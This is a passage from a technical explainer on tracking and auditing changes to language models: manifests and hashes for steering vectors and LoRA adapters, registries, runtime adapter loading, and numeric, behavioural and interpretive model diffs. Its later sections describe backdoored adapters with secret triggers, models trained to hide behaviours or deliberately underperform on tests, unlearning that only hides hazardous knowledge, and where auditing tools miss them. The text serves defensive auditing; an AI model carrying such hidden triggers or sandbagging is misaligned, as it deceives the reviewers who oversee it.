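The configuration file is a good start on a version record, but it has two weaknesses. First, the example that Ko and colleagues print identifies its model by name, and the steering settings identify the vector by its location on disk. If an engineer saves a new vector in the same place, the model's behaviour changes but the configuration file doesn't. A hash of each file would reveal the change. Second, callers can override the steering settings in a single request, so even a perfect configuration file doesn't establish which settings a request used.

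vLLM-Lens lets users send the steering vector inside a request. Cooney's *vLLM-lens* documents a request with fields for the vector, its layers, its scale, the token positions and whether to match norms. The same request loads a LoRA adapter, which needs its own manifest. The package comes from a UK government code repository. Its download page gives a hash for each file and the exact version of the source code it was built from, but the vector in the example request has no identifier.

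vLLM processes tokens from many requests together in a batch to use its hardware efficiently. Suppose three requests contribute five, one and four tokens. The model handles ten residual-stream vectors at once, stacked as the rows of a table. vLLM-Lens looks up where each request begins and ends, and if only the second request includes a steering vector, it adds αv to the sixth row and leaves the other nine unchanged.

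Two customers can therefore send the same prompt to the same model name at the same moment, on the same hardware, and get answers from models that behave differently. Steer similarly restores a saved copy of Gemma in 5 to 12 seconds, then loads the vector for the concept the visitor chose.

A server log that contains only the model's name and the prompt is not enough to explain such a difference. Ko and Chen's slides on *vLLM.hook* (2026) show the input to a steered model as "Prompt + Config", and a log should keep both. For each request, the server should record the identifier of the configuration in effect after any overrides. It should explicitly mark unsteered requests as unmodified, because an empty field could also mean that logging failed.

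### An example manifest

The following manifest describes a hypothetical steering vector for Gemma. All hashes are shortened, and all except the one for the vLLM-Lens package are invented.

```json
{
  "base_model": "sha256:4b1e...",
  "vector": "sha256:a07c...",
  "layers": [41],
  "layer_numbering": "first layer = 0",
  "position_in_layer": "residual stream, after the MLP",
  "coefficient": 0.55,
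  "normalisation": "none",
  "tokens": "all, including the prompt",
  "other_modifications_in_order": [],
  "precision": "bfloat16",
  "software": "vllm-lens 1.1.0, sha256:30eb...",
  "source_data": "sha256:d93f...",
  "method": "mean difference over 70 pairs, code commit 7e21..."
}
```

The version's identifier can be the hash of the manifest, say 3f9a. The team then has to write every manifest in a fixed format, because 0.55 and 0.550 are the same coefficient but produce different hashes. Approvers' names and deployment dates belong in a separate record that refers to 3f9a, so that a second approval doesn't create a new version of an unchanged configuration.

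Now suppose an engineer raises the coefficient to 0.75. One line of the manifest changes:

```diff
-  "coefficient": 0.55,
+  "coefficient": 0.75,
```

The base model, the vector file and the source data keep their hashes, so a registry that tracked only those files would show no change. The manifest's hash does change, say to c81d. The approval of the earlier version, 3f9a, doesn't cover c81d, which needs its own tests, including tests for side effects on safety. A request log entry then needs only a request number, a time and "c81d", and an investigator can use the hash to look up the rest.

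A slider that lets users choose any coefficient creates more versions than anyone can test. Results at 0.55 and 0.75 don't guarantee what happens at 0.65, since Hewitt's vector performs different tasks at different coefficients. An operator can avoid this by offering a few fixed strengths, as Steer does, giving each its own manifest, and rejecting any other value.

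## How are adapters versioned and matched to a base model?

An adapter normally comes as two files. The weights file holds the thin matrices B and A, and a short configuration file names the base model and sets the adapter's rank and scale. A team that retrains its adapters every week soon has dozens of these pairs, and each pair is only known to work with the base model it was trained on. A registry can organize the pairs, but matching them to the right base is harder because the software often identifies the base only by a name entered by hand.

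### Revisions, aliases and promotion

A registry gives each revision a permanent identifier and never changes that revision's contents. If a team retrains revision 7 of its customer-support adapter, the result becomes revision 8, and revision 7 stays as it was. Customers' software usually requests an alias instead of a numbered revision. An alias is a name, such as "support-production", that the operator can point at any revision. The operator releases revision 8 by moving the alias from 7 to 8, and can roll back the release by moving the alias back to 7.

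Aliases make logs harder to interpret. Suppose the operator moved the alias "support-production" to another revision at 14:00, and a customer complains about an answer from that afternoon. If the log contains only the alias, the operator can't tell which revision produced the answer unless the registry kept the alias's history. Even then, requests from around 14:00 remain uncertain, because servers may not all pick up the change at the same moment. The server should therefore log the revision it used.

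Registries also keep lineage links, which connect a revision to its base model, its training data and the previous revision. Many teams add promotion stages, which are tests a revision must pass before the production alias can point to it. *MinT* (Chen, Cheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2026), a report on the adapter system at the company Mind Lab, gives an example. Mind Lab screened training recipes on a small set of legal tasks, then ran the best ones on the full LawBench test. Recipe v11 set a record on the small set but scored 0.486 on the full test, just below the older v10's 0.489, so Mind Lab dropped it. Mind Lab kept a later recipe, v23, which scored 0.508. Chance might explain the small gap between v10 and v11, but Mind Lab could compare them only because it froze each adapter before testing it.

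### How MinT separates revisions from records

Mind Lab built MinT for reinforcement learning, in which a trainer repeatedly samples answers from a model, scores them and adjusts the adapter. The adapter keeps changing during this process, while evaluators and customers need one that stays the same. MinT therefore stores an adapter revision separately from a policy record. ("Policy" is the usual word in reinforcement learning for a trained behaviour.)

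A revision is a frozen copy of the adapter at one training step, stored in the file layout that the serving software reads. The policy record is an editable entry that lists the base model version, the adapter's rank and the matrices the adapter modifies. It also points to the latest training checkpoint, the sampled answers that the trainer may still use and every revision exported so far.

If the trainer exports a revision at step 200 and continues to step 240, the policy record points to the newer checkpoint, but customers still get the revision from step 200. If the team then exports and releases step 240 and it turns out worse, the operator can select step 200 again without retraining. *MinT* also allows only one training session per policy record. Two engineers who want to continue from the same point each get their own record, so neither can overwrite the other's work.

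Adapters are small enough for a team to store every revision. One of Mind Lab's adapters for Qwen3-4B takes up 252 MiB, while the same model with an adapter merged in takes up 8.1 GB. A hundred adapter revisions would therefore need about 26 GB, compared with more than 800 GB for a hundred merged models.

MinT also prevents requests from selecting an adapter's files until it has written a metadata entry marking them complete. A worker may crash partway through writing the files, or after writing them all but before reporting success. If the crash comes before the entry is written, the caller can retry, and a cleanup job can delete the leftover files. Databases use a similar commit step for the same reason. As a result, the audit trail has an entry for every revision that anyone could have used.

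To find the adapter for a request, MinT looks up the customer-facing name, finds the policy record and chooses one of the policy's exported revisions. It passes that revision to a server, which assigns it a local number. The same number may refer to a different revision on another server, so a log that records only the number doesn't reliably identify the revision.

Before a server accepts a revision, MinT checks that the base model family, the modified matrices, the rank and the tensor layout (how the file arranges its tables of numbers) match what the server holds. These checks mostly establish that the adapter fits, not that the server holds the exact weights the adapter was trained on, and *MinT* mentions no hash of the base weights. For example, Meta's eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 models have the same architecture, so an adapter for one fits the other. The base version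 in the policy record should tell them apart if it is correct.

MinT records each evaluation score with the adapter revision, the base model, the modified matrices, the scoring program, the serving path and the prompt renderer, which is the code that turns a conversation into the model's input. A change to anything on this list other than the revision can alter the score while the adapter stays the same. Before attributing a served score to a revision, MinT compares the adapter loaded alone with the same adapter on the shared server. This helps separate faults in loading or routing from faults in the adapter.

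An audit trail should record when users could first select an adapter, as well as when it was registered. MinT can register 16 new adapters in 1.66 seconds, but loading them takes much longer and can delay other customers' requests. In one test, MinT spent 409 seconds loading 32 registered adapters in the background before it let users select them. The registration time alone would have dated that change almost seven minutes too early.

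### What the million-adapter test measured

To test the catalogue at scale, Mind Lab built one million adapter revisions for a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters. The build took 38.5 hours, produced no errors and spread the adapters over 100 groups of files, or shards. Mind Lab then checked a sample of 256 adapters from across all 100 shards by opening their files and reading tensors from them, and all 256 passed.

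This is good evidence that a registry can hold a million entries and find their files. If Mind Lab chose the 256 at random, the failure rate could still be as high as about 1.2% (at 95% confidence), or nearly 12,000 unreadable adapters.

The audit doesn't test how the adapters behave. An adapter filled with random numbers, or one trained for the wrong customer, would open just as well. MinT built about seven adapters a second, so it is unlikely that anyone trained each one separately. *MinT* presents the million adapters as a test of naming and storage, which is a fair description.

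In the same experiment, MinT repacks each adapter from 37,248 small tensors into 672 larger ones to speed up loading. The size barely changes, from 110.8 MB to 105.6 MB, but the packed file has different bytes and therefore a different hash, and ordinary vLLM can't read it. A registry that accepts packed files needs a lineage link from each one to its original, or the two will look like unrelated adapters to an auditor.

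### Mismatched and empty adapters on public hubs

MinT trains the adapters it serves, so it can record the base model itself. A team that downloads an adapter from the Hugging Face Hub, a public site for sharing models, depends on the uploader for this information, which can appear in the adapter's configuration file and on the page the uploader writes to describe it. Aharon, Glazer and Aharon (2026), in *Audit Before You Merge*, found an adapter whose page presented it as compatible with Llama 3.1 while its configuration file named Llama 3. A signature could have confirmed who uploaded the adapter, but not which of the two statements was right.

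Aharon and colleagues discovered this while studying how much a model forgets when somebody merges several adapters into it. They audited each candidate with two checks. The declared base had to match their own base exactly, and the adapter had to make a weight change of at least a minimum size. They measured the size as

‖Δ‖ = √(Σ ‖s·BA‖²)

where s is the adapter's scale and the sum runs over all the matrices it modifies. In words, the formula squares every entry of the weight change, adds up the squares and takes the square root. The four adapters that passed had sizes between 1.1 and 16.6. The Llama 3 adapter measured about 46. Another adapter, offered as a coding specialist, measured 0.02, although its file took up 160 MB. Loading it had almost no effect on the model.

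The researchers then measured how each faulty adapter affected a merge. They added the adapters' weight changes to Llama 3.1 at full strength and tested the result on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems.

| Merged into Llama 3.1 | GSM8K score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 70.7% |
| The four audited adapters | 61.5% |
| The four, plus the near-empty adapter | 61.2% |
| The four, plus the Llama 3 adapter | 38.1% |
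| Two of the four, plus both faulty adapters | 49.1% |

The last row shows the adapter set the researchers originally planned to use. With that set, merging seemed to lower performance by 21.7 points. With the audited adapters, it lowered performance by 9.2 points. The faulty adapters had therefore inflated the apparent loss by about 12 points, which the paper's summary rounds to "about 10". Nearly all of that inflation came from the Llama 3 adapter.

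The experiment shows that one unsuitable adapter can distort a whole comparison, and that checking the declared base would have kept this one out. It doesn't prove that the mismatch caused the damage. The Llama 3 adapter makes a change almost three times as large as any of the audited ones, so it might have damaged Llama 3, its correct base, too. A test on that model would have settled the question, but Aharon and colleagues report none.

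A quick look at the outputs would not have caught the faulty Llama 3 adapter. On ten short prompts, the model with this adapter chose the same next token as the unmodified model 80% of the time, which is within the 60% to 80% range of the audited adapters. The same test did catch the near-empty adapter, because the model's choices with it matched the unmodified model's every time.

The size check is useful for finding empty adapters and little else. One audited adapter with a size of 1.07 lowered the GSM8K score by 5.3 points when used alone, while another 15 times as large lowered it by 4.7 points.

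To find out how common these faults are, the researchers searched the Hub for adapters for Llama 3.1 and Mistral 7B v0.3 and sampled 40 results for each. Only six of the 80 passed both checks. Eighteen would not load, and 41 of the remaining 62 declared a different base. The sample shows how often a person who picks an adapter from search results would get one for the wrong base. It doesn't show that over 90% of public adapters are broken, because almost all the Mistral adapters listed version 0.1 or 0.2 as their base and may work well with those versions.

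Matching adapters to a base model by name can reject compatible adapters and accept incompatible ones. Aharon and colleagues compared each adapter's declared base with the name of a copy of Llama 3.1 uploaded by another organisation, NousResearch. Taken literally, that rule would reject an adapter whose declared base is Meta's own upload of the same model. It would also accept an adapter whose declared base had the right name, even if somebody had since replaced the weights under that name. Hashes would solve both problems. The researchers published a hash for their base model, which lets others confirm that they are using the same one, but they could not check adapters against it because an adapter's configuration file identifies its base only by name. The hash also covers only the first three weight files, so it would not detect a change confined to a later one.

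The configuration file should have its own hash because it affects the model's answers. Three of the audited adapters have rank 32 and a scaling number of 64. The software divides the scaling number by the rank and multiplies BA by the result, 2. With a different setting in the file, it divides by the square root of the rank instead and multiplies BA by about 11.3. Changing that setting would therefore make the adapter more than five times as strong without altering the weights file. The fingerprints in *Audit Before You Merge* cover only the weights files, so they would not reveal this change.

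A merged model's record also needs the strength at which each adapter was added. When the researchers added the four audited adapters at half strength instead of full strength, the merged model scored 70.5% instead of 60.3% on GSM8K and 56.1% instead of 44.5% on a programming test. A lineage entry that listed only the four adapters would not distinguish the two models.

### Why an adapter depends on exact weights

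Training fits an adapter to the base model it starts from. For example, if one weight in the base is 2.3 and the task needs 2.5, training produces an adapter that adds 0.2. If an operator then compresses the base by rounding its weights to whole numbers, the weight becomes 2 and the total is 2.2. Training on the compressed base would have produced an adapter that adds 0.5. If the software also rounds the adapter, 0.2 becomes zero and the correction is lost. Updating the base causes the same kind of error. If an update moves the weight from 2.3 to 2.6, the total becomes 2.8.

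*CAR-LoRA* (Khan, Tan and colleagues, 2026) found that compressing a base model can make an adapter trained on the uncompressed version much less accurate. An adapter trained on the uncompressed Llama 3.1 model with eight billion parameters raised the model's GSM8K score from 19.6% to 38.9%. With the same adapter, the score fell to 21.9% when the model was compressed to eight bits per weight, and to 16.3% at four bits, below the uncompressed model's score without an adapter.

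A new adapter trained on the eight-bit model scored 38.5%, so the compressed model could still do the task, and the loss came from pairing it with the original adapter. It is less clear how much of the loss came from compressing the base. Khan and colleagues describe compressing both the base and the adapter in one passage, but only the base in another, so rounding the adapter may explain part of the drop.

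Their remedy is to compress the base in a randomly chosen way during each round of training, so that the adapter learns to work with many versions. The adapter scored 38.4% at eight bits and 38.5% in one four-bit format. The method took 20 passes through the training data instead of five. A team that uses it can serve one adapter revision on several kinds of hardware, but should still record which compressed base it used for each request.

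The evidence on how base updates affect adapters is weaker. Khan and colleagues state that adapters trained on an older base perform poorly on a newer one, but also that LoRA adapters are robust to such updates without special training. They simulated four updates by training the base further on successive public datasets. On one question-answering test, their adapter scored between 68.2% and 68.8% throughout. They describe a steeper decline for ordinary adapters but don't quantify it. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) say only that frequent updates "may invalidate" adapters already in service.

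These simulated updates were probably gentler than a commercial release, in which a provider may retrain the model's whole style of answering. An operator can't tell in advance which kind an update will be, so the practical rule is to treat an old adapter on a new base as a new version, even though the adapter's files and hashes haven't changed, and to test it before moving the alias.

### Loading adapters while the server runs

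Serving software differs in whether an operator can change the set of adapters without a restart, and AMD's *LoRA Adapters*, the documentation for its AIM Engine, describes both options. In static mode, the default, the operator lists the adapters when creating a service and can't edit the list afterwards. In dynamic mode, the operator can add or remove adapters at any time. The mode is fixed at startup, so nobody can switch a static service to dynamic while it is running.

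In static mode, each new adapter requires a new deployment, which gives reviewers an obvious point at which to approve it. However, a harmful adapter is slower to remove, because the running server keeps using it until a restart, even if its files have been deleted. Dynamic mode is meant to avoid that delay, but it lets the adapter list change while the server is running, so the list needs its own history.

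AIBrix and NVIDIA's Dynamo both add adapters at runtime through vLLM. AIBrix's *Lora Dynamic Loading* explains that the operator must first turn on a vLLM flag that permits runtime changes. Anyone with the right permissions can then create an adapter entry in Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many machines. NVIDIA's *LoRA Adapters* also describes Kubernetes entries, as well as a more direct method, which is to send the server a web request with the adapter's name and the address of its files. The example request includes no credentials and has no field for a hash, a reason or an approval, so operators should restrict access to the server by other means.

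| Software | How it identifies the base | What its status reports |
|---|---|---|
| AMD AIM Engine | The adapter's declared parent must be the service's base model | Whether the files are on disk |
| AIBrix | A name, and labels on the running servers | Each loading phase, with the time |
| NVIDIA Dynamo | A name, when the operator uses Kubernetes | Which adapters are loaded, and how many servers are ready |

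AMD's check is the strictest of the three, since a mismatch stops the service from starting. But the operator creates the parent entry and decides which parent each adapter declares. If somebody trained the adapter on a different version of the model and declared the wrong parent, the check passes. AIBrix relies on text labels, which an operator also chooses.

In AMD's system, the status "Downloaded" means only that the adapter's files have reached the disk. AMD has postponed the feature that would report whether the engine loaded or rejected them. AIBrix gives more detail, with an example in which an adapter started at 19:14:50, was assigned a server at 19:14:52 and became ready at 19:14:55. An audit trail needs the time the adapter became ready.

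Someone without permission to edit the adapter list may still be able to change what runs, because the examples from all three systems point to a storage address without a hash or a fixed revision. vLLM Hook's file paths for steering vectors have the same weakness. NVIDIA's example address ends in "customer-support-v1", but that is only a folder name, and anyone who can write to the folder can replace the adapter inside.

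Caching can make this worse. NVIDIA's software keeps a local copy of each adapter it downloads. Suppose two servers have loaded an adapter and somebody then replaces the files at the same address. If one server loses its cached copy and downloads the adapter again, it gets the new files while the other keeps using the old ones, and both report the same adapter name. The loading request should therefore include the expected hash, and the server should refuse files that don't match it.

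A request can also be answered without the adapter. NVIDIA's troubleshooting advice covers cases where the unmodified base model answers when the user expected the adapter. Possible causes include a wrong name in the request and a server that never loaded the adapter. When one server processes the prompt and another generates the reply, both need the adapter. A log of only what the customer requested would not show this fault, so adapters need the same per-request record as steering vectors.

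### Keeping identity beside the weights

Even a correctly configured endpoint may serve several adapters under one name. *Macaron-V1* (2026) describes a model that Mind Lab trained with MinT and released in August 2026. Customers see a single model name, Macaron-V1-Venti, which covers one base model and four adapters, for chat, agent tasks, coding and user interfaces. The chat adapter routes each new message to one of the four, which generates the answer and a short summary. The server keeps the summary for later turns and never shows it to the customer.

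One conversation can therefore involve all four adapters, and an error in the coding adapter's summary might affect a later answer from the chat adapter. The server's names for the adapters, L0 to L3, don't identify revisions either. Mind Lab could retrain the coding adapter and load it as L2 again, so an investigator would need a record of which revision produced each turn. Mind Lab also offers a version with the coding adapter merged into the base, which avoids the routing step but makes that adapter harder to remove later.

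*SLAI T-Rex* (2026), a report from the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute on training DeepSeek models, says that a model's identity belongs in a manifest in the same directory as the weights, because the served model name, internet address and port identify only where requests go. The institute retrains whole models, so its system applies to adapters only by analogy, but the same reasoning applies because an adapter's files also move between machines and endpoints.

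In the T-Rex system, each stage writes its own manifest as soon as it finishes. The stages are two rounds of training, conversion to a standard file format, deployment and evaluation. Each manifest names the previous stage and is stored beside the weights, with a copy in a central registry. Anyone who receives the weights therefore also receives their history, even if the registry is offline. Comparing the two copies can also reveal tampering, since someone who replaces the weights could edit the manifest beside them but might not have access to the registry.

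The system grades the evidence for each link between records. The best grade, "exact_manifest", means that one stage read the manifest of the stage before it. "Path_match" means that two records contain the same file location, and "missing" means that there is too little information to connect them. These grades are an improvement, since most records of this kind would only show a link or leave it out. "Path_match" is still weak evidence, because a later training run may have overwritten the files at that location. File hashes would reveal the change, but *SLAI T-Rex* doesn't include them in the fields it lists for its manifests. Evaluation can also run without a deployment manifest, in which case nobody can automatically trace the scores to particular weights.

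A manifest for an adapter could combine this placement with the hashes that the public hubs lack. All the values here are invented:

```json
{
  "adapter_weights": "sha256:5c90...",
  "adapter_config": "sha256:e17b...",
  "base_weights": "sha256:4b1e...",
  "base_precision": "bfloat16",
  "previous_revision": "sha256:88d2...",
  "training_run": "support-tone, step 240",
  "source_data": "sha256:0fa6..."
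}
```

The manifest omits the alias and the endpoint name because an operator can change both without changing the adapter. Before loading the adapter, the server can hash its own base weights and compare the result with the hash in the manifest. This would distinguish Llama 3 from Llama 3.1 regardless of what the uploader wrote on the adapter's page, as long as the person who trained the adapter recorded the hash at the time. If an older adapter has only the base model's name in its configuration file, the team can still create a manifest but should mark the link to the base as unconfirmed until somebody has tested the pair.

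## How can a reviewer see what changed?

A reviewer who compares hashes can learn that two versions of a model differ, but not how. Programmers reviewing a software update can use a diff tool to find the, say, 50 lines that changed instead of auditing a million. Anthropic uses this analogy to explain model diffing, the study of how one model differs from another. For a model, a reviewer can compare the numbers in the two versions (a numeric diff), compare their answers (a behavioural diff), or use a tool that tries to describe the change in words (an interpretive diff).

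### Numeric diffs

A model file stores its weights in named blocks called tensors, most of which are matrices. A numeric diff subtracts each old tensor from the new one and lists which of them changed, by how much, and with what rank. Here is a small example:

```
      5   1            6   3                 1   2
W =   5   7     W' =   7  11     W' − W =    2   4
```

The usual measure of size is the Frobenius norm, which Aharon and colleagues used to audit adapters. The norm is √(1 + 4 + 4 + 16) = 5 for this change and 10 for the original matrix W, so the change is half the size of W. The change has rank one because its second row is twice its first.

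The effect of the change depends on the input, so neither figure determines it. For the input (1, 2), the old matrix gives (7, 19) and the new one gives (12, 29). For the input (2, −1), which has the same length, both matrices give (9, 3). If ordinary text produced activations like (2, −1) and a secret phrase produced activations like (1, 2), the change would do nothing until somebody typed the phrase.

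Small changes can also matter a lot. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) note in *Delta-Crosscoder* that training on a narrow topic often changes a model's internal activations only slightly and in few places, yet has a large effect on its behaviour. Barry's edit of Qwen matched Astra's scores while changing an eighth as many weights.

A large numeric diff can correspond to no change in the model's output. If an engineer doubles every number in an adapter's B matrix and halves every number in its A matrix, the whole weights file changes but the product BA stays the same, so a diff tool should compare the products. Reordering the neurons in an MLP, with matching changes to its inner and output matrices, also changes many numbers without changing the output.

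Rounding can change the rank. If the 4 in the example became 4.01 when the software saved the file, the second row would no longer be exactly twice the first, and the rank would be two. A more useful report lists the singular values, which measure how strongly a change acts along each of its independent directions. Here they would be about 5.01 and 0.002, so the reviewer could see that the change is still effectively rank one.

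A numeric diff is most useful for checking scope. If an engineer asked for approval to edit layers 15 and 19 and the diff lists a tensor in layer 3, the reviewer has a clear reason to stop. The check requires both the original and edited weights, and without the originals a reviewer has to use less direct methods.

### Behavioural diffs

In a behavioural diff, a team runs both versions on the same prompts and compares the answers. Using the same prompts makes the test much more sensitive. Suppose the old version answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly and the new one 780. If the two versions had received different questions, the two-point difference would have a standard error of about 1.8 points, and chance could easily explain it.

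If both versions answer the same 1,000 questions, the team can count how many answers changed. Suppose 30 went from right to wrong and 10 from wrong to right. If the modification made no real difference, the 40 changes should split about evenly, and a split at least as uneven as 30 to 10 would occur only about twice in a thousand tests. The other 960 questions don't affect this comparison because both versions got them right or both got them wrong.

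Rare behaviours need far more prompts. If a model does something harmful in a fraction p of its answers, the probability of seeing no case in n prompts is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives approximately

p = 3/n

If a reviewer finds no harmful answers in 1,000 prompts, the true rate could be as high as 0.3% at 95% confidence. At that rate, a service with a million requests a day would give 3,000 harmful answers daily. Ruling out a rate above one in 10,000 takes 30,000 prompts with no harmful answers. These figures assume that the prompts are a random sample of real use and that whoever grades the answers recognises the behaviour. If the behaviour depends on a secret trigger, the test will miss it unless a prompt contains that trigger, however many prompts the reviewer runs.

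Two runs of the same model can also differ. Most services choose each token partly at random. Turning that off doesn't remove all the variation, because computers round their sums and the result can depend on the order of addition. In bfloat16, 257 rounds to 256, so adding 1 to 256 twice gives 256, while adding 2 gives 258. Servers usually add in a more precise format, so the errors are much smaller. But the order can change with the hardware or the number of other requests in the batch, and when two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny error can change which one the model picks. The rest of the answer may then differ too.

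A reviewer can measure the noise by first running the old version twice and comparing the results. If the two runs disagree on 20 of the 1,000 questions, about ten in each direction, noise could account for half of the 40 changes in the example above, but it would not account for the imbalance between 30 and ten.

A team can look for changes without deciding in advance what they might be. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) collected answers from pairs of models to 1,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations. A language model described the differences between each pair of answers, software grouped similar descriptions, and a language model summarised each group as a hypothesis, such as "the new version uses more tables". Another model then judged each hypothesis on 500 new prompts.

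The method needs no access to weights, so customers can use it on commercial models. Kempf and colleagues compared two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and found style changes that Google had not documented. Tables appeared in 13.9% of the newer version's answers, up from 0.7%, and equations in 11.1%, up from 5.2%. The researchers confirmed both figures by searching the text directly.

Another test used a Qwen model trained on risky financial advice. The method correctly found that the model gave harmful advice, but the judge detected this behaviour in only 3.4% of the answer pairs. A test with 50 prompts would have had about an 18% chance of missing it. The method also showed that the average answer had shrunk from 496 tokens to 68, a side effect that a test aimed at harmful advice could miss.

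The method failed on a Gemma model trained to assume that its users are women. It detected shorter and less detailed answers, which were real side effects of the training, but not the assumption itself. The model never expressed the assumption in its answers to the 1,000 prompts, few of which gave it an opportunity. The 3/n rule would have correctly put the rate below 0.3% for conversations of this kind, but that bound doesn't apply to conversations where users ask for advice about clothes or health.

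The format of a test's questions also affects what a reviewer sees. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues steered 16 models that had backdoors (hidden behaviours that a trigger switches on) and found that multiple-choice tests can miss the damage steering does to written answers. Multiple-choice tests can also make a change look more thorough than it is. Shone and Dunlap examined models trained to forget hazardous facts about cybersecurity ("unlearning") and concluded that most of the methods appear to hide the facts rather than remove them.

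The figures for that experiment come from an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026). When the models had to choose A, B, C or D, some scored close to the 25% expected from guessing. The researchers then removed the letters and compared the probabilities that each model gave to the full text of the four answers. Fourteen of the 23 models still ranked the correct answer first for most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning.

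### Training a model to describe its own changes

An interpretive diff could, in principle, reveal a behaviour that none of the prompts bring out. *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (Goel, Kim et al., 2025) presents Diff Interpretation Tuning, a method that trains an adapter to make a modified model answer questions about its own modification.

They began by making changes whose meaning they knew. For each of 4,760 topics, they trained a separate rank-1 adapter that made a model bring up the topic, but only if the prompt began with a secret code. One model mentioned basketball when the user's code started with 432 and answered normally otherwise. The researchers then trained a single interpreter adapter on 4,660 of these changes. In each training step, the model ran with the weights

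W + Δᵢ + BA

where W is the base model, Δᵢ is one of the known changes and BA is the interpreter. The software asked the model what topic it had been trained on and adjusted B and A to make the correct topic more likely, leaving W and Δᵢ alone. If this works across thousands of changes, the interpreter should also work on a change it has never encountered.

The interpreter described the topics of the 100 remaining changes. A language model graded the answers from 1 to 5 for similarity to the true topic, and the interpreter averaged 4.76 with Qwen3-4B. Asking the modified model directly scored 1.21, and guessing the topic from its answers to 20 ordinary questions scored 1.38. The interpreter still scored 4.58 when the trigger was an invisible character at a random place in the prompt, although it had been trained only on triggers that were numeric codes.

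Goel and colleagues trained a second interpreter on adapters that had learned from invented news stories. Its job was to recover the headline behind the stories. Each interpreter was nearly useless at the other's job:

| Interpreter for Qwen3-4B | Hidden topics | News headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on hidden topics | 4.76 | 1.25 |
| Trained on news stories | 1.22 | 4.22 |
| None, model asked directly | 1.21 | 1.00 |

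A reviewer seldom knows what kind of change an unfamiliar adapter contains, so this is a serious limitation. The method also failed when the researchers trained it to report the trigger, a three-digit code, instead of the topic. It got none of the 100 test cases right on any of five models. The researchers suggest that triggers may be inherently harder to find, just as it is easier to see that a program can print "yes" than to find the password that makes it do so. They call this explanation partly speculative. A reviewer could therefore learn that an adapter's hidden topic is basketball and still be unable to reproduce the behaviour.

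Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) made some progress on the first problem in *Introspection Adapters*. They used a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, and a wider range of planted behaviours, and added a training stage that rewards accurate reports over invented ones. They tested the adapter on AuditBench, a set of 56 models that have hidden behaviours and were trained not to disclose them. An automated investigator with the adapter identified the behaviour in 59% of cases, compared with 53% for the next-best tool.

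That success rate is generous, because the investigator could make ten guesses about each model and needed only one to be right. A reviewer who received the same list might have to follow nine false leads. Shenoy and colleagues acknowledge a high rate of false positives. The adapter tends to report behaviours from its training data even when a model has none of them, especially with the unmodified base model.

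In one of their experiments, 33.0% of the adapter's answers about two models that deliberately underperform on tests mentioned this behaviour, as did 15.8% of its answers about AuditBench models that don't have it. A single answer is therefore weak evidence. A reviewer who collected 100 answers could clearly distinguish 33 mentions from 16, provided they already knew the ordinary rate for similar, harmless models.

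### Comparing the model neuron by neuron

Training an interpreter takes a lot of compute, and its reports are hard to check. Shone and Dunlap instead compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the base model. The neurons are easy to match because fine-tuning keeps the model's layout.

The comparison is useful only if a reviewer can tell what a neuron does. Many neurons respond to several unrelated subjects, so researchers had largely given up on interpreting them individually. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to the residual stream as well as what activates them. For example, one neuron in Llama 3.1 responds to questions about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and about the author of the fourth Gospel, and in both cases it makes the word "John" more likely. In the cases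 they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

Fine-tuning seems to reuse the functions that neurons acquired in the original training, so if a neuron that promotes words about food is much more active in the new version, a reviewer has a specific change to investigate. Comparing the two versions can also trace a change to a small number of neurons. 凤凰网 reports that in some of the unlearned models, resetting a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons to their earlier state brought back some of the suppressed answers.

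To find out whether this helps with hidden behaviour, the researchers ran blind audits of 68 LoRA adapters, 63 of them from public sources. Of these, 58 had a hidden behaviour and ten were clean. Claude Opus 5.5 acted as the auditor and examined each of the 58 three times with each of three sets of tools:

| What the auditor could use | Correct audits |
|---|---|
| The model's outputs | 40% |
| Outputs, plus steering along the directions that fine-tuning changed most | 61% |
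| All of that, plus readings from neurons | 75% |

The neuron readings added 14 points, and the steering added 21. One adapter made the model talk about Israeli food, but only when the year was 2027 or later. No test prompt mentioned 2027, so the behaviour never appeared in the outputs. The auditor with neuron readings still identified it all three times.

These figures also come from 凤凰网, which gives no false-alarm rate for the ten clean adapters. Claude Opus 5.5 also graded the audits, using descriptions of what each adapter had been trained to do. Most of the hidden behaviours were planted for research, and an adapter trained on a single odd behaviour may show clearer traces of it than a commercial adapter trained on mixed data.

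### Monitoring a direction in the weights

A reviewer worried about one trait can test for it without a full description of the change. *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* (ICLR 2026) starts with two small fine-tuning runs, one that induces a behaviour and one that induces its opposite. Subtracting the second weight change from the first gives a direction, w, in weight space. Adding w to a model's weights strengthens the behaviour, and subtracting w weakens it.

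The same direction can serve as a monitor. For a new weight change Δ, the reviewer calculates the cosine similarity

cos = (Δ · w) / (‖Δ‖ ‖w‖)

which is 1 if the two point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposed. The 2 by 2 change from earlier, written as a list, is (1, 2, 2, 4). If w is (0, 3, 0, 4), both lists have length 5, their product is 6 + 16 = 22, and the similarity is 22/25 = 0.88. Doubling Δ would leave the similarity the same, so the reviewer needs the norm as well.

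The researchers built an "evil" direction and used it to look for emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task, such as giving bad financial advice, makes a model behave badly in general. They report "preliminary evidence" that similarity to this direction can reveal the problem, without anyone having to find a prompt on which the model misbehaves. But the monitor covers only traits for which someone has built a direction from the same base model, and a reviewer can't tell from a high score what the model will do or when. Reviewers therefore have reason to test an adapter more thoroughly when its score is high, but not to skip tests when it is low.

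### False alarms

Hidden behaviours are probably rare among the changes a company reviews, so even a modest false-alarm rate can produce more false alarms than real detections. Suppose that ten of 1,000 adapters have hidden behaviours, and that a tool catches 75% of them but also flags 10% of the clean ones. It would flag seven or eight real cases and 99 harmless adapters. A team that investigated every alarm would find nothing about 93% of the time and might soon stop looking carefully.

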